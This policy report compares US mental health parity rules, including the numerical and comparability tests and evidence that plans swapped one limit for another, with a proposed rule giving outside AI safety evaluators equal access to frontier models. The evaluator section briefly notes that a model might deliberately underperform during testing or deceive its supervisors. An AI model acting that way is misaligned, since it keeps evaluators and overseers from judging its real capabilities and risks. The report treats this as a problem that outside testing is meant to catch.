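# US mental health parity law as a precedent for equal-access rules in AI safety evaluation

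## Health insurance limits, parity law and outside testing of AI models

Mental health parity law is a set of US federal statutes that forbid health plans from restricting mental health care more tightly than other medical care. Congress passed the first in 1996 and the main one, the Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act (MHPAEA), in 2008. "Mental health care" here includes addiction treatment, which federal parity law has covered since the 2008 act. The statutes compare a plan's coverage of mental illness with its own coverage of ordinary physical illness, called medical/surgical benefits, and prohibit less favorable terms for mental illness. They do not require a plan to cover mental health care or set a level of care that every patient must get.

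A parity rule could also govern access to AI models. Companies that build the most capable models let their own staff use and examine them in ways that outsiders cannot. A law could require these companies to give outside safety testers at least the same access as their employees. Whether such a law would work depends partly on how easily companies could get around it, and almost thirty years of experience with mental health parity law provide evidence on that point.

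### How a health plan restrains the use of care

Most private health coverage in the United States comes through a job. About 165 million people under 65 had employer coverage in 2023, according to KFF's *The Regulation of Private Health Insurance*. The employer and the employee pay a premium, and the plan pays part of the cost of care. *Private Health Insurance* (Forsberg, Rosso and Fernandez, 2023), a primer for members of Congress, describes how plans hold down their spending.

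The most visible limit is cost sharing, which makes patients pay part of the price of care so that they use less of it. A deductible is the amount a patient must spend in a year before coverage begins. A copayment is a fixed sum for each service, such as $30 for an office visit, and coinsurance is a percentage of the price, such as 10 percent for an operation. Once the patient's spending for the year reaches an out-of-pocket limit, the plan generally pays the rest. A plan can also cap the number of hospital days or office visits it covers each year.

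Plans also limit care in ways other than setting the patient's price. Most have a network of doctors and hospitals that have agreed to the plan's rates, and a patient who goes outside it pays more or, in some plans, the entire bill. A plan may require prior authorization, which is its approval before treatment, or step therapy, in which the patient has to try a cheaper treatment first. Nearly all coverage also depends on medical necessity, meaning that the plan pays only for care the patient needs. The plan may accept the doctor's judgment of that, or it may review the claim and refuse to pay. A patient can look up a copayment or a visit cap before enrolling, but it is much harder to find out how a necessity review will go or whether the network's therapists have free appointments.

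### Why insurers limited mental health care more tightly

Before parity laws, health plans usually had separate rules for mental health coverage. The Health Affairs policy brief *Enforcing Mental Health Parity* (2015) lists higher cost sharing, tighter caps on hospital days and visits, separate annual and lifetime dollar limits, and different prior authorization requirements.

Insurers limited mental health coverage partly because of stigma and partly for economic reasons. The Congressional Research Service's *Mental Health Parity* set out the economic reasons in June 2008, a few months before MHPAEA became law. Insurers thought that mental disorders were hard to define, and that long psychotherapy and extended hospital stays were expensive, unpredictable in cost and often ineffective. But the Surgeon General's 1999 review of the research had already found that effective treatments existed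 for most mental disorders.

A better-founded worry was moral hazard, the tendency of people to use more of a service when insurance makes it cheaper. In studies of traditional insurance, which paid for each service with little supervision, this response was about twice as large for mental health care as for general medical care. So even an insurer with no prejudice against psychiatric patients would still have had a reason to charge them more per visit.

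Insurers also feared attracting costly members, a problem known as adverse selection. If one plan in a market covers therapy generously and its rivals do not, people who expect to need a lot of therapy will tend to choose it. Its costs and then its premium rise, and healthier members leave for cheaper plans. Insurers can foresee this, so each has a reason to make its plan a little less attractive to people with mental illness than competing plans are. Coverage can then shrink across the whole market, even if every insurer would offer more provided the others did too. The Congressional Research Service noted that some health economists defended parity on this ground, arguing that a common minimum for all plans would stop insurers from competing wastefully to avoid sick people.

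Parity law sets a minimum standard but does not remove insurers' motive to limit mental health care. McGuire (2016) argued in *Achieving Mental Health Care Parity Might Require Changes in Payments and Competition* that parity rules can end discrimination in the terms of coverage but push it into tactics that are harder to regulate, such as restrictive networks or low payments to clinicians. On this view, changing how plans earn their money or how they compete is a stronger remedy than stricter enforcement.

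By the time Congress passed MHPAEA, plans had come to rely less on price to limit mental health care. Many had handed their mental health benefits to managed behavioral health care organizations, specialist contractors that influence treatment through prior authorization, written treatment protocols and financial incentives for clinicians. Pacific Bell, a telephone company, brought in managed behavioral care for its employees in the early 1990s and cut its mental health spending by 13 percent. According to the Congressional Research Service, the number of people using mental health care went up. The savings came from fewer outpatient sessions per patient, fewer hospital admissions, shorter stays and lower prices for each service. Measured by the number of people using care, access had improved, even though the typical patient was getting less of it. Some of the lost sessions may have been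 unnecessary, and the figures do not show whether patients fared worse.

### The law and its regulators

*The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act (MHPAEA)*, an official summary from the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), lists the main dates for the parity law up to 2024. CMS handles parity for the federal health department.

- **1996:** The Mental Health Parity Act barred large employers' plans from setting lower annual or lifetime dollar limits on mental health benefits than on medical/surgical benefits.
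- **2008:** MHPAEA extended the duty of equal treatment to copayments, deductibles, visit caps and treatment limits in general, and to care for addiction.
- **2013:** A final federal rule set out one test for numerical limits and another, based on comparability, for limits such as prior authorization.
- **2021:** Under an amendment enacted in the last days of 2020, plans had to start documenting how their non-numerical limits on mental health care compared with those on medical/surgical care.
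- **2024:** A new rule told plans to collect data on patients' access to care and to act on material differences.
- **2025:** In May the responsible departments announced, in their *Statement of U.S. Departments of Labor, Health and Human Services, and the Treasury* (2025), that they would not for the time being enforce the parts of the 2024 rule that went beyond the 2013 one.
- **2026:** The Department of Labor issued new enforcement guidance in September, and Bettelheim (2026), in *Trump administration takes on mental health parity*, reported that a proposal for a new rule was due by the end of the year.

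Which authority regulates a health plan depends largely on who bears the financial risk. Some employers buy a policy from an insurance company, which bears the loss if employees' care costs more than expected. States license insurance companies and are their main regulators. Other employers, especially large ones, are self-insured. They pay the claims themselves and typically hire an administrator, often an insurance company, to process claims and assemble the provider network. State insurance law mostly does not apply to self-insured private plans. Employees may not notice the difference, since the same company's name can be on their insurance card either way.

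Three federal departments enforce parity. Labor and the Treasury share jurisdiction over private employers' plans. In a report to Congress, the U.S. Department of Labor counted about 2.5 million such plans, covering an estimated 133 million people in 2020. Health and Human Services, acting through CMS, oversees the plans that state and local governments provide for their employees. It also steps in where a state does not enforce parity against insurers. Health Affairs found that in 2015 officials in five states (Alabama, Missouri, Oklahoma, Texas and Wyoming) had concluded that they lacked the authority to enforce MHPAEA. By 2022 CMS was the direct enforcer in three. According to KFF's *Mental Health Parity at a Crossroads*, the Department of Labor has only limited power to act directly against insurance companies, even though those companies often design and run the benefits that employers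 sponsor.

### Frontier developers and outside evaluators

The AI models discussed here are stored as very large files of numbers called weights, which developers produce by training the models on data. Anyone who has a model's weights can run it, modify it and record what happens inside it as it works. Some companies publish their weights. Others keep them on servers they control and let the public use the model only through an app or a programming interface, on terms the company sets. Equal access is mainly a question about these closed models, since anyone can download published weights.

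A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for independent audits of such companies, includes those whose general-purpose systems are no more than a year behind the best on a broad range of capability tests. It also includes companies that substantially extend someone else's model, through further training or significant new features, but not those that only build products on top of one. A company can stop qualifying if its systems don't keep up as the best models improve.

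These companies always have models, or versions of models, that the public cannot use. A company may not have released a new model yet, may keep a system for its own research, or may decide that a system is too dangerous to sell. It may supply selected customers with a version that has fewer guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse harmful requests. Developers also withhold details of how a model might help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, because publishing them could help someone do so, and they keep their training methods from competitors. Brundage and colleagues accept that much of this secrecy is legitimate. The secrecy also means that people who test only the public product may learn little about the systems the public cannot use.

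Outside evaluators are people or organizations, not employed by the developer, who test its models for safety. METR, an American nonprofit, measures how long and difficult a task a model can complete on its own. Apollo Research looks for signs that a model will deceive the people supervising it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, examines models for serious risks, including their usefulness to attackers. Both it and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, have tested some models before release. According to Brundage and colleagues, this government testing found safety problems that developers then fixed before the models went on sale. This supports their case for outside scrutiny, but METR and Apollo Research employees are among the paper's many authors, and evaluators have an interest in wider access.

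How much an evaluator can find out depends on the access the developer provides. A tester with an ordinary account can send the model requests and read the answers. If the model refuses to explain how to break into a power company's network, the tester learns that the guardrails worked that time, but almost nothing about whether the model could give a correct explanation without them. To find that out, the tester needs a version without the guardrails. Other questions require access to the model's intermediate reasoning or internal workings, or to training records and interviews with staff. A capable model might also perform badly on purpose during a test, a possibility that Brundage and colleagues raise, and the tester may not be able to detect this from the final answers alone.

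The evaluator needs the developer's agreement for nearly all of this, because the weights and records are on the developer's machines. Brundage and colleagues found that, as of January 2026, developers typically gave outsiders access to non-public material through individually negotiated contracts. They also found that the public rarely saw the terms, and that developers could substantially influence an assessment's timing, its scope and what the evaluator published afterwards. An evaluator who hopes for another contract also has a reason to stay on good terms with the developer, whatever the current contract allows.

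A legal duty of equal access would take the decision away from the developer, at least formally, but a developer might still be able to obey the law on paper while keeping evaluators from learning much. It might interpret "model" so narrowly that the term excludes the version without guardrails. It might require evaluators to pass a vetting process that ends only after the launch they wanted to examine. Or it might grant access in general and then refuse particular requests as unnecessary for safety, much as a health plan can cover psychotherapy but refuse to pay for a patient's next ten sessions.

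The comparison between parity law and access to AI models is original to this report, and it has to be useful despite some clear differences between the two, beginning with motive. An insurer that makes mental health care hard to get saves money on claims and may drive away its most expensive members. A developer, which has no such claims to pay, is more likely to limit an evaluator's access because it wants to secure its model weights, protect trade secrets, meet a release date, or avoid an embarrassing result.

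## Limits that can be counted and limits that cannot

The 2013 rule uses a calculation to test numerical limits and a comparison of the plan's methods to test all other limits. The comparison leaves much more room for argument.

The eCFR's *Parity in mental health and substance use disorder benefits*, the government's online text of the regulation, defines financial requirements as deductibles, copayments, coinsurance and out-of-pocket maximums. Treatment limitations are limits on the scope or duration of treatment. Some are quantitative, such as a cap of 50 outpatient visits per year. The rest are nonquantitative treatment limitations (NQTLs), which limit treatment in some way other than by a number, such as by requiring prior authorization. Here, "quantitative limit" covers both financial requirements and quantitative treatment limitations, because both go through the same calculation.

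Two restrictions fall outside this scheme. Excluding all treatment for a particular disorder from coverage is not a "treatment limitation" under the regulation's definition. Annual and lifetime dollar caps are subject to a separate test, which dates from the 1996 act. That test now has little effect because the Affordable Care Act of 2010 banned such caps on essential health benefits, which include mental health care.

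### The numerical test

A plan first sorts its benefits into six classifications: in-network inpatient care, out-of-network inpatient care, in-network outpatient care, out-of-network outpatient care, emergency care, and prescription drugs. It then compares mental health benefits only with medical/surgical benefits in the same classification, so it cannot defend a high charge for therapy by pointing to a high charge for a hospital stay. It must also sort both kinds of care by the same standards. The three departments published the rule and their reasons for it in the Federal Register as *Final Rules Under the Paul Wellstone and Pete Domenici Mental Health Parity* (2013), which gives an example. If a plan counts skilled nursing facilities as inpatient care, it must do the same with any residential psychiatric treatment it covers.

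Next, the plan takes one type of limit, such as copayments, and checks whether it applies to "substantially all" medical/surgical benefits in the classification. That means at least two thirds of them, measured by the dollars the plan expects to pay over the year. Those dollars include the patient's share of each bill because the departments wanted to count the whole benefit. If the type of limit doesn't meet the two-thirds threshold, the plan may not apply it at any level to mental health care in that classification.

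If the type of limit passes, the next step is to find its predominant level, the level that applies to more than half of the medical/surgical benefits subject to that type of limit. The plan's limit on mental health care can be no stricter than that level.

Take a plan that expects to pay $10 million for in-network outpatient medical care next year, divided like this:

| Copayment | Expected payments | Share of all $10 million | Share of the $7 million with a copayment |
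|---|---|---|---|
| None | $3 million | 30% | – |
| $20 | $2 million | 20% | 29% |
| $30 | $4 million | 40% | 57% |
| $50 | $1 million | 10% | 14% |

Copayments apply to $7 million of the $10 million. That is 70 percent, which is more than two thirds, so the plan may charge copayments for outpatient therapy. The $30 copayment applies to $4 million of that $7 million, or 57 percent, which makes $30 the predominant level. The plan may therefore charge up to $30 for a therapy session, but not $50, even though some of its medical patients pay $50.

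Suppose the same plan covers only 30 physical therapy visits a year, and physical therapy accounts for $800,000 of the $10 million. The cap applies to only 8 percent of medical spending in the classification, well below two thirds, so the plan may not cap psychotherapy visits at all. A cap of 100 visits would be unlawful, and so would a cap of 30, even though it matches the physical therapy cap. To keep any cap on psychotherapy, the plan would have to cap about $6.7 million worth of medical care, which would affect far more of its members.

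If no single level covers more than half, the plan may add levels together, starting from the strictest, until the total passes half. The mildest level in the group then becomes the ceiling. In an example from the regulation, 12.5 percent of the spending that carries a copayment is at $50, 37.5 percent at $20, 25 percent at $15 and 25 percent at $10. The two highest levels add up to exactly half, so the plan must also include the $15 level. Its therapy copayment can be no more than $15, although more of its medical spending is at $20 than at any other level.

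Because the test counts dollars and not visits, its result depends heavily on where the boundaries of a classification lie. Many plans charge a copayment for office visits and coinsurance for other outpatient services, such as surgery. If each group made up half of outpatient spending, neither copayments nor coinsurance would reach two thirds, and the plan could use neither for mental health care. After plans pointed out that this way of charging was common, the departments let them test office visits separately from all other outpatient services. They also allowed separate tests for different tiers of a network, as long as the plan sets the tiers on reasonable grounds and ignores whether a provider treats mental or physical illness. But they refused to allow separate tests for generalists and specialists, which would have let a plan compare therapists only with specialists, whose copayments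 tend to be higher.

Medical and mental health care must also share any deductible or other limit that builds up over the year. A plan with a $300 medical deductible and a separate $100 mental health deductible breaks this rule, even though the mental health deductible is lower. A shared deductible can still fail in one classification. If it applies to only 60 percent of emergency medical spending, for example, the plan may not apply it to psychiatric emergencies.

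The plan's motives and clinical opinions don't affect any of this. The regulation allows the plan to forecast its spending by "any reasonable method", which leaves it some discretion, but anyone who has the forecast can check the result.

### What counts as a nonquantitative limit

Since the definition of an NQTL covers whatever the numerical category leaves out, the departments added a list of examples. The 2013 version contains:

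- medical management standards that limit or exclude care as medically unnecessary, inappropriate, experimental or investigative;
- the design of the formulary, the plan's list of covered drugs;
- the design of network tiers;
- standards for admitting providers to the network, including what the plan pays them;
- methods for working out "usual, customary, and reasonable" charges;
- step therapy, also known as a "fail first" policy;
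- exclusions for patients who did not complete a course of treatment;
- restrictions by location, type of facility, provider specialty and similar criteria.

The list is illustrative. In the Federal Register, the departments named other limits that must pass the same test, including exclusions for court-ordered care, exclusions for clinical social workers' services, and network adequacy.

An NQTL can include numbers, as when a plan approves hospital care seven days at a time or pays therapists $90 a session. The regulation's examples suggest a working distinction that the definition alone does not make obvious. A cap of 20 visits ends coverage after the twentieth visit for every patient, while a review at that point ends coverage only if the reviewer decides it should. Similarly, a low fee restricts care only if it leads therapists to stay out of the network. The effects of the review and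 the fee depend on someone's judgment or reaction, so nobody can determine them from the plan document alone.

### Comparable, and no more stringent

A plan may impose a nonquantitative treatment limitation (NQTL) on mental health care only if the "processes, strategies, evidentiary standards, or other factors" behind it are comparable to those behind the same limit on medical/surgical care in the same benefit classification, and the plan applies them no more stringently. Both conditions apply to the plan "as written and in operation", so its policy documents and its reviewers' conduct must both comply.

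The four terms overlap, and the departments did not define them until 2024. Factors are what a plan considered, such as fast-growing costs. Evidentiary standards are the evidence and thresholds it used to weigh those factors. Strategies are the practices and internal metrics it used to design the limit. Processes are the steps it uses to apply the limit, including the reviewers' qualifications and the time they have for each case.

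In the first example in the 2013 rule, a health plan requires prior authorization for every inpatient stay, medical or psychiatric. In practice, it routinely approves medical stays for seven days before requiring a treatment plan from the doctor, but psychiatric stays for only one day. The health plan violates the rule even though its written requirement is the same for everyone. A health plan also violates the rule if it uses comparable criteria for prior approval of outpatient care but penalizes a missing approval differently, cutting the benefit by 25 percent for medical patients and paying nothing for mental health patients.

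A later example in the eCFR concerns a plan that covers a combination of buprenorphine and naloxone, a medicine for opioid addiction. The plan states that it bases its authorization rules for drugs on independent clinical guidelines and never departs from them. It does follow the guidelines for medical drugs, but it requires a new authorization for this drug every 30 days, which the guidelines do not support. The plan therefore violates the parity rule in operation.

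None of this requires equal results. In another 2013 example, a plan reviews hospital stays while the patient is still there (concurrent review), but only for conditions whose length of stay is hard to predict. It reviews any condition with a coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the average, above 0.8. If stays for a condition average ten days, a standard deviation of more than eight days triggers review. Sixty percent of mental health conditions and addictions exceed this threshold, compared with only 30 percent of medical conditions. The departments concluded that the plan complies because it applied the same threshold to everything and the gap came from the conditions themselves, whereas the plan itself had created the difference between the one-day and seven-day approvals.

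The departments also accepted a neutral rule about credentials that can have the same lopsided effect. A plan may require everyone in its network to have supervised clinical experience. State licensing already guarantees this for psychiatrists, psychologists with doctorates and medical providers with master's degrees, so in practice only therapists with master's degrees have to provide extra proof.

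According to the departments, "disparate results alone" do not mean that an NQTL violates the rule. This is reasonable, since hardly any threshold will affect two different sets of illnesses equally. But a plan usually has several ways to measure unpredictability, and it could choose the one that flags the most psychiatric stays. The departments did rule out standards "specifically designed to restrict access" to mental health care. Proving that a standard was designed this way would take evidence of how the plan chose it, which an outsider is unlikely to have.

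The 2024 rule dropped the example about concurrent review and made material differences in access a strong indicator of a violation, but the departments are not enforcing these parts, among others. Arnall Golden Gregory's *DOL Signals Continued MHPAEA Enforcement Amid Rulemaking Reset*, a law firm's summary, reports that the departments told a federal court in March 2026 that they would not defend the rule there. So for now, federal enforcement still follows the 2013 approach to unequal results.

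### Cases near the boundary

The departments treat a review that begins at the tenth therapy visit as an NQTL, even though it resembles a visit cap. In their example, a plan covers nine outpatient mental health visits without authorization, then requires authorization and approves at most five more visits at a time. For medical care, the same plan requires authorization after the first visit and approves as many visits as the patient's treatment plan calls for. The departments found a violation because the plan treated every mental health condition alike but judged each medical patient individually. They did so even though the plan could argue that it favors mental health patients, who get nine visits before they need authorization, while medical patients get one.

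The answer might be different if the plan also reviewed physical and speech therapy at the tenth visit, for the same reasons, and could approve more visits just as freely. The 2013 rule allows a plan that requires authorization for physical, occupational, speech, cognitive and behavioral therapy lasting more than six months. That plan had weighed costs, fraud and clinical evidence, among other factors, in a comparable way for mental health and medical care, and had documented the process. The legality of a session count that triggers a review therefore depends on how the plan chose it and applies it.

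Step therapy is on the regulation's list of NQTLs, and a plan may use it if it treats psychiatric and medical drugs comparably. The exceptions can still violate parity. In an example that the departments added in 2024, a plan excuses medical patients from trying the cheaper drug first if delay could have severe *or* irreversible consequences, but psychiatric patients must show consequences that are severe *and* irreversible. The plan violates the rule even though it took these criteria from an outside organization. The example relies on a ban on biased sources, which is in the unenforced part of the rule, but the 2013 test would probably produce the same result. Under that test, the departments had already rejected a plan that refused all coverage of antidepressants carrying the Food and Drug Administration's most serious warning but let doctors request exceptions for other drugs with the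 same warning.

A lower fee schedule for therapists is harder to challenge. The departments let a plan consider many factors in setting fees, including the supply of providers, demand, training, the local market and the rates paid by Medicare, the federal program for older people, as long as it applies them comparably. Bettelheim cites an analysis by the Kennedy Forum, an advocacy group, which found that four large insurance networks paid between 16 and 59 percent less for mental health and addiction treatment than for physical care. Under the 2013 rule, even a 59 percent gap is a reason to investigate but is not in itself a violation. In a 2024 example of a violation, a plan follows its written formula for everyone, then takes a further fixed percentage off the fees of mental health providers who are not physicians, but not off those of their medical counterparts. That plan is easy to catch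 because it departed from its own formula. A regulator would have much more trouble catching a plan that weighed "market need" a little differently for therapists from the start.

A rule can also be identical for every patient and yet be easier to satisfy for some illnesses. Suppose a plan keeps paying for treatment only while the records show measurable improvement. After knee surgery, a physical therapist can report how many degrees the joint bends. With depression, much of the evidence is what the patient says, perhaps scored on a questionnaire. Someone with schizophrenia may be doing well if their symptoms stay stable for a year, even without improvement.

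If the plan's reviewers accept a surgeon's general remark that the knee is better but want scores from the psychiatrist, they apply the rule more stringently to mental health care, and the plan violates the parity rule. If they are equally demanding with both, the concurrent review example suggests that the plan complies, however many more psychiatric patients lose coverage. A patient's lawyer could cite a different example from 2013, in which a plan took its standards for each field of medicine from experts in that field. The departments approved that plan even though the standards led to different numbers of visits. If orthopedic experts helped write the measurable-improvement rule and psychiatric experts did not, the lawyer could argue that the plan's processes were not comparable, and the 2013 text supports both that reading and the one under which the plan complies.

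### Why the departments did not use numbers throughout

Some people who commented on the rule before 2013 wanted the departments to apply the numerical test to nonquantitative treatment limitations (NQTLs) too. The departments replied that such limits "cannot be evaluated mathematically". They explained this only briefly, but the test does require levels that can be ranked by strictness. A $50 copayment is stricter than a $30 one, but whether a review by a nurse after three days is stricter than a review by a psychiatrist after seven depends on how often each reviewer denies care and whether those denials are correct.

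The two-thirds threshold would also give strange results. A plan might require prior authorization for 40 percent of its outpatient medical spending, choosing the services most prone to waste and fraud. Under the threshold, it could not require authorization for any outpatient mental health care, even at a clinic with suspicious bills. If it raised the share to 70 percent, it could require authorization for every therapy session. At 70 percent, the comparability test is stricter. The departments thought it unlikely that a plan could reasonably subject all mental health care in a classification to a limit that applied to only some of the medical care.

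This reflects the view that managing care has legitimate uses. The grounds the departments accepted for prior authorization include how well a treatment works, how much its cost and quality vary, how much discretion the provider has over its length, and how often claims of that type are fraudulent. Each could justify a closer review of back surgery or a long course of psychotherapy. Without any review, an insurer would pay for some useless treatment, and its members would cover the cost through their premiums.

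Treatments in the two kinds of care also do not match one to one. Some commenters suggested comparing the limits on particular pairs of treatments, such as rehabilitation after an injury and rehabilitation for addiction. The departments declined because they saw no reliable way to decide which treatments were equivalent and because plans differ in what they cover.

The departments were less indulgent toward plans that used clinical differences as a general excuse. The interim rule of 2010 had allowed mental health limits to differ where "recognized clinically appropriate standards of care" permitted it. Some plans apparently relied on this to apply a limit to all mental health care in a classification but to only a few medical services. In March 2011 the health department asked a panel of clinical experts when the exception would be justified. The panel could not identify any situation that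 called for the exception, partly because the comparability test was already so flexible. The departments removed it in 2013.

That flexibility has pleased few people. According to Bettelheim, employers complain that the standards for compliance are too subjective and too technical, while patient advocates say that insurers still do not cover mental health care adequately. The departments returned to the idea of numerical tests for NQTLs in a 2023 proposal, published in the IRS's *Internal Revenue Bulletin* (2023). The Labor Department's enforcement guidance of September 2026 sets three priorities, all of which concern NQTLs. Becker's Behavioral Health's *Trump administration narrows mental health parity enforcement focus* lists them as treatment limitations and exclusions, medical necessity standards and reviews, and network adequacy.

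An investigator with a spending forecast can check a copayment in a few minutes, but checking a nonquantitative treatment limitation (NQTL) requires knowing why the plan adopted it, how the plan treats medical care in the same classification, and what its reviewers do from day to day. The plan holds nearly all of this information, and since 2021 federal law has required plans to set it out in a written comparative analysis.

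## Whether insurers replaced one kind of limit with another

A plan that must drop its visit cap because it fails the numerical test could try to recover the savings through prior authorization, which faces only the comparability test. Congress passed parity laws in 1996 and 2008, so there are two chances to check whether plans replaced one kind of limit with another. The first law regulated dollar limits but not visit caps, and the second regulated nearly all limits.

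### Replacement, residue and management

People who accuse insurers of evading parity law may mean any of three things. The first is replacement, in which a plan adds a new restriction to serve the same purpose as a banned one. For example, a plan might raise its lifetime limit on mental health spending from $50,000 to $1 million, as the 1996 act could require, and in the same year cut the number of visits it covers from 40 to 20. The second is residue, an old restriction that the law never covered, such as a 20-visit cap that the plan had before 1996 and could lawfully keep. The third is management, the ordinary checking of whether care is needed, which a plan would do without any parity law and also does for medical patients.

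A patient may get the same 20 sessions whether or not the insurer replaced one limit with another, so identifying a replacement requires evidence about the plan's history. A replacement should appear around the time the law takes effect, or slightly earlier if insurers anticipate it. Comparison with plans that the law did not force to change shows how much limits would have tightened anyway. If prior authorization spreads through medical and mental health care at the same pace, the likely cause is a general effort to control costs.

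Some restrictions fit none of these descriptions neatly. For years, a plan may have had a rule that allowed it to review long courses of therapy, but seldom used it because the visit cap ended treatment first. Once the cap is gone, a reviewer applying that old rule decides how much therapy the patient gets. A researcher who compared the plan's documents from before and after the law would find that the plan had only loosened its terms.

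### What employers did after the 1996 act

The main evidence of replacement comes from GAO's *Mental Health Parity Act* (2000). Between November 1999 and February 2000, GAO, Congress's audit agency, mailed a questionnaire to a random sample of private employers with more than 50 workers. It excluded most states whose own parity laws went further than the federal act, leaving 26 states and the District of Columbia. The response rate was 52 percent, with usable answers from 863 employers that offered mental health benefits. GAO weighted these answers to represent about 103,000 employers. Each employer described its most popular plan with mental health benefits and the terms it had offered in December 1996.

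Most employers complied with the act. The share whose plans had equal dollar limits for mental health and medical care rose from about 55 percent in 1996 to 86 percent in 1999, and more than three quarters of those that had changed their limits cited the act as a significant or primary reason. The 14 percent without equal limits in 1999 were breaking the law. Labor Department investigators had found a similar rate of violations, 12 percent, among 215 plans they checked.

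About 65 percent of the newly compliant employers had made at least one other term of their mental health coverage stricter since 1996, compared with 26 percent of employers that had not changtheir dollar limits. That second group combines employers that already had parity in 1996 with those that still lacked it in 1999.

| Change to mental health benefits since 1996 | Newly compliant employers | Other employers |
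|---|---|---|
| At least one term made stricter | 65% | 26% |
| Fewer office visits covered | 51% | 11% |
| Fewer hospital days covered | 36% | 11% |
| Higher ceiling on the patient's yearly costs | 18% | 7% |
| Higher coinsurance for office visits | 11% | 3% |

A visit cap can make a generous dollar limit worthless. Suppose a plan pays $100 a session for up to 20 sessions a year. It spends at most $2,000 a year on a patient's therapy, so the patient would need 25 years to use up even a $50,000 lifetime limit. As long as the cap stays, raising the limit to $1 million costs the plan nothing for outpatient therapy.

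GAO's appendix also allows a rough comparison with medical care. The share of plans that capped mental health visits rose from 60 percent in 1996 to 75 percent in 1999, while the share that capped medical visits rose from 6 to 8 percent. The share that capped hospital days rose from 63 to 76 percent for mental health and from 8 to 10 percent for medical care. A general cut in health benefits would not explain this difference. But not every mental health term got worse. Among plans that charged coinsurance for mental health visits, the median rate fell from 50 to 30 percent.

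The timing, the comparison group and the medical trend all point to replacement, but to less of it than the 65 percent figure suggests. Equal dollar limits spread to roughly 31 percent of employers. If those employers would otherwise have tightened their plans at the same rate as the rest, the act accounts for 39 of the 65 percentage points, which means it led about 12 percent of all employers to tighten their plans. Limits left over from before the act were far more common. In 1999, 87 percent of the plans that complied with the act still had at least one term that was stricter for mental health care. Since 60 percent of plans had already capped visits in 1996, most of the caps in force in 1999 were probably older than the act.

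The survey has weaknesses that affect the comparison with 1996. In *Mental Health Parity Act*, Allen (2000) told a Senate committee that GAO could not determine whether 51 percent of the employers had equal dollar limits that year, because they did not know or did not answer. Small employers and those in the South were the most likely not to provide this information. The rise from 55 to 86 percent therefore compares two different sets of respondents. The newly compliant employers may also have differed from the others in ways unrelated to the act. An employer that kept low dollar limits until Congress banned them may already have been more eager to save money on mental health care, or it may have switched to a new insurer's standard package, which changed several terms at once.

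Employers gave mixed explanations. When GAO asked about changes to visit caps, 17 percent of respondents said the act was the main reason and 13 percent said the main reason was something else, but the question did not separate tighter caps from looser ones. When asked why they had not applied for the exemption the act offered to plans whose claims costs rose by at least 1 percent, only 5 percent said they had redesigned their benefits to offset the act's cost. Eighty-one percent thought their changes had left employees' access to mental health services about the same, though GAO did not ask the employees.

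In nearly all the replacements GAO measured, employers exchanged a dollar limit for another numerical limit, a cap on visits or hospital days, which the 1996 act allowed. About 14 percent of respondents said they had added managed care features, such as case reviews or provider networks, to their mental health benefits since 1996, but GAO did not report whether newly compliant employers did this more than others. The survey is therefore strong evidence that plans swapped limits, but almost no evidence that they replaced numerical limits with non-numerical ones.

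### Caps and copayments after 2008

MHPAEA closed off the substitutes that employers had used in the 1990s. The broadest study of what plans did next was led by Goplerud at NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, for the federal health department. His literature review repeats GAO's figures of 51 and 36 percent as if they described all 863 employers, which makes the earlier replacement look much more common than it was. His own data come from other sources, the largest of which was a database kept by the benefits consultant Aon Hewitt, with 12,384 plan options from 252 mostly large employers. The table gives the share of plans with stricter terms for in-network mental health care than for medical care.

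| Stricter term for mental health care | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly limit on hospital days | 54% | 12% | 7.5% |
| Limit on outpatient visits | 56% | 11% | 6.5% |
| Outpatient charges, in plans with one rate for all doctors | 13% | 5% | 2% |
| Outpatient charges, in plans with a higher rate for specialists | 28% | 9% | 5% |

Most employers had to comply from January 2010, so the timing of the steepest fall is consistent with the act having caused it. Only about a quarter of the plan options were in the database in all three years, so part of the change could come from a different mix of plans. But limits at smaller employers changed in the same direction. In a separate sample of 240 plan documents from midsized employers, the share with stricter visit limits for mental health fell from about 80 percent before the act to about 20 percent after it.

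*The Mental Health Parity and Addiction Equity Act (MHPAEA) Evaluation Study* (Thalmayer et al., 2016) found an even sharper drop, using 2008 to 2013 benefit data from Optum, a large insurer that manages mental health benefits for large employers. Some of these benefits were "carve-outs", run separately from the employer's medical plan, and others were "carve-ins", which were part of it. According to Psychiatric News (2016), between 66 and 90 percent of the plans had yearly limits on hospital or outpatient mental health care in 2008 and 2009. By 2011, fewer than 1 percent of carve-outs and 3 percent of carve-ins did. The researchers guessed that plans found it simpler to drop the limits than to match them to medical ones. So few plans capped medical visits at all that, under the numerical test, they had little choice.

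Copayments took longer to settle, and here plans did look for leeway in the rules. Many plans charged more for specialists than for primary care, and the act alone did not make clear which rate should apply to therapists. The share of these plans charging the specialist rate for mental health visits rose from 32 percent in 2009 to 61 percent in 2010. Some of them had previously charged even more than the specialist rate, but the share charging the lower, primary care rate also fell, from 34 to 26 percent. The interim rule of February 2010 barred plans from comparing mental health visits with specialist visits alone. By 2011, only 25 percent of these plans used the specialist rate, while 56 percent used the primary care rate.

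Goplerud interprets this as plans trying to follow the law as they understood it at the time. That is plausible, and it suggests that many plans will choose the strictest number a rule seems to permit. When Aon Hewitt ran the full legal calculation on a different set of 230 plan options for 2011, almost a fifth still had therapy copayments that failed it.

Employers could also have reached parity by making medical benefits worse or by dropping mental health coverage. Goplerud found no plan in the two sets he tested that had tightened medical benefits for this purpose. In a national employer survey from 2010, 1.6 percent of firms said they had dropped mental health coverage because of the act.

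### Prior authorization after 2008

If plans had replaced the caps with review and authorization rules, those rules should have become more common as the caps disappeared. Goplerud has less evidence on this, and some of it counts against the plans. The actuarial firm Milliman examined the 2010 documents of 124 large employers' plans and found that 28 percent had stricter prior authorization rules for mental health care than for medical care, and 8 percent required medical necessity only for mental health care. But Milliman had no figures for earlier years, so these rules may well have predated the act. It also did not ask the plans for clinical reasons for the differences, which the interim rule allowed as a defense. For most plans, that rule did not take effect until January 2011, after the plan year Milliman examined.

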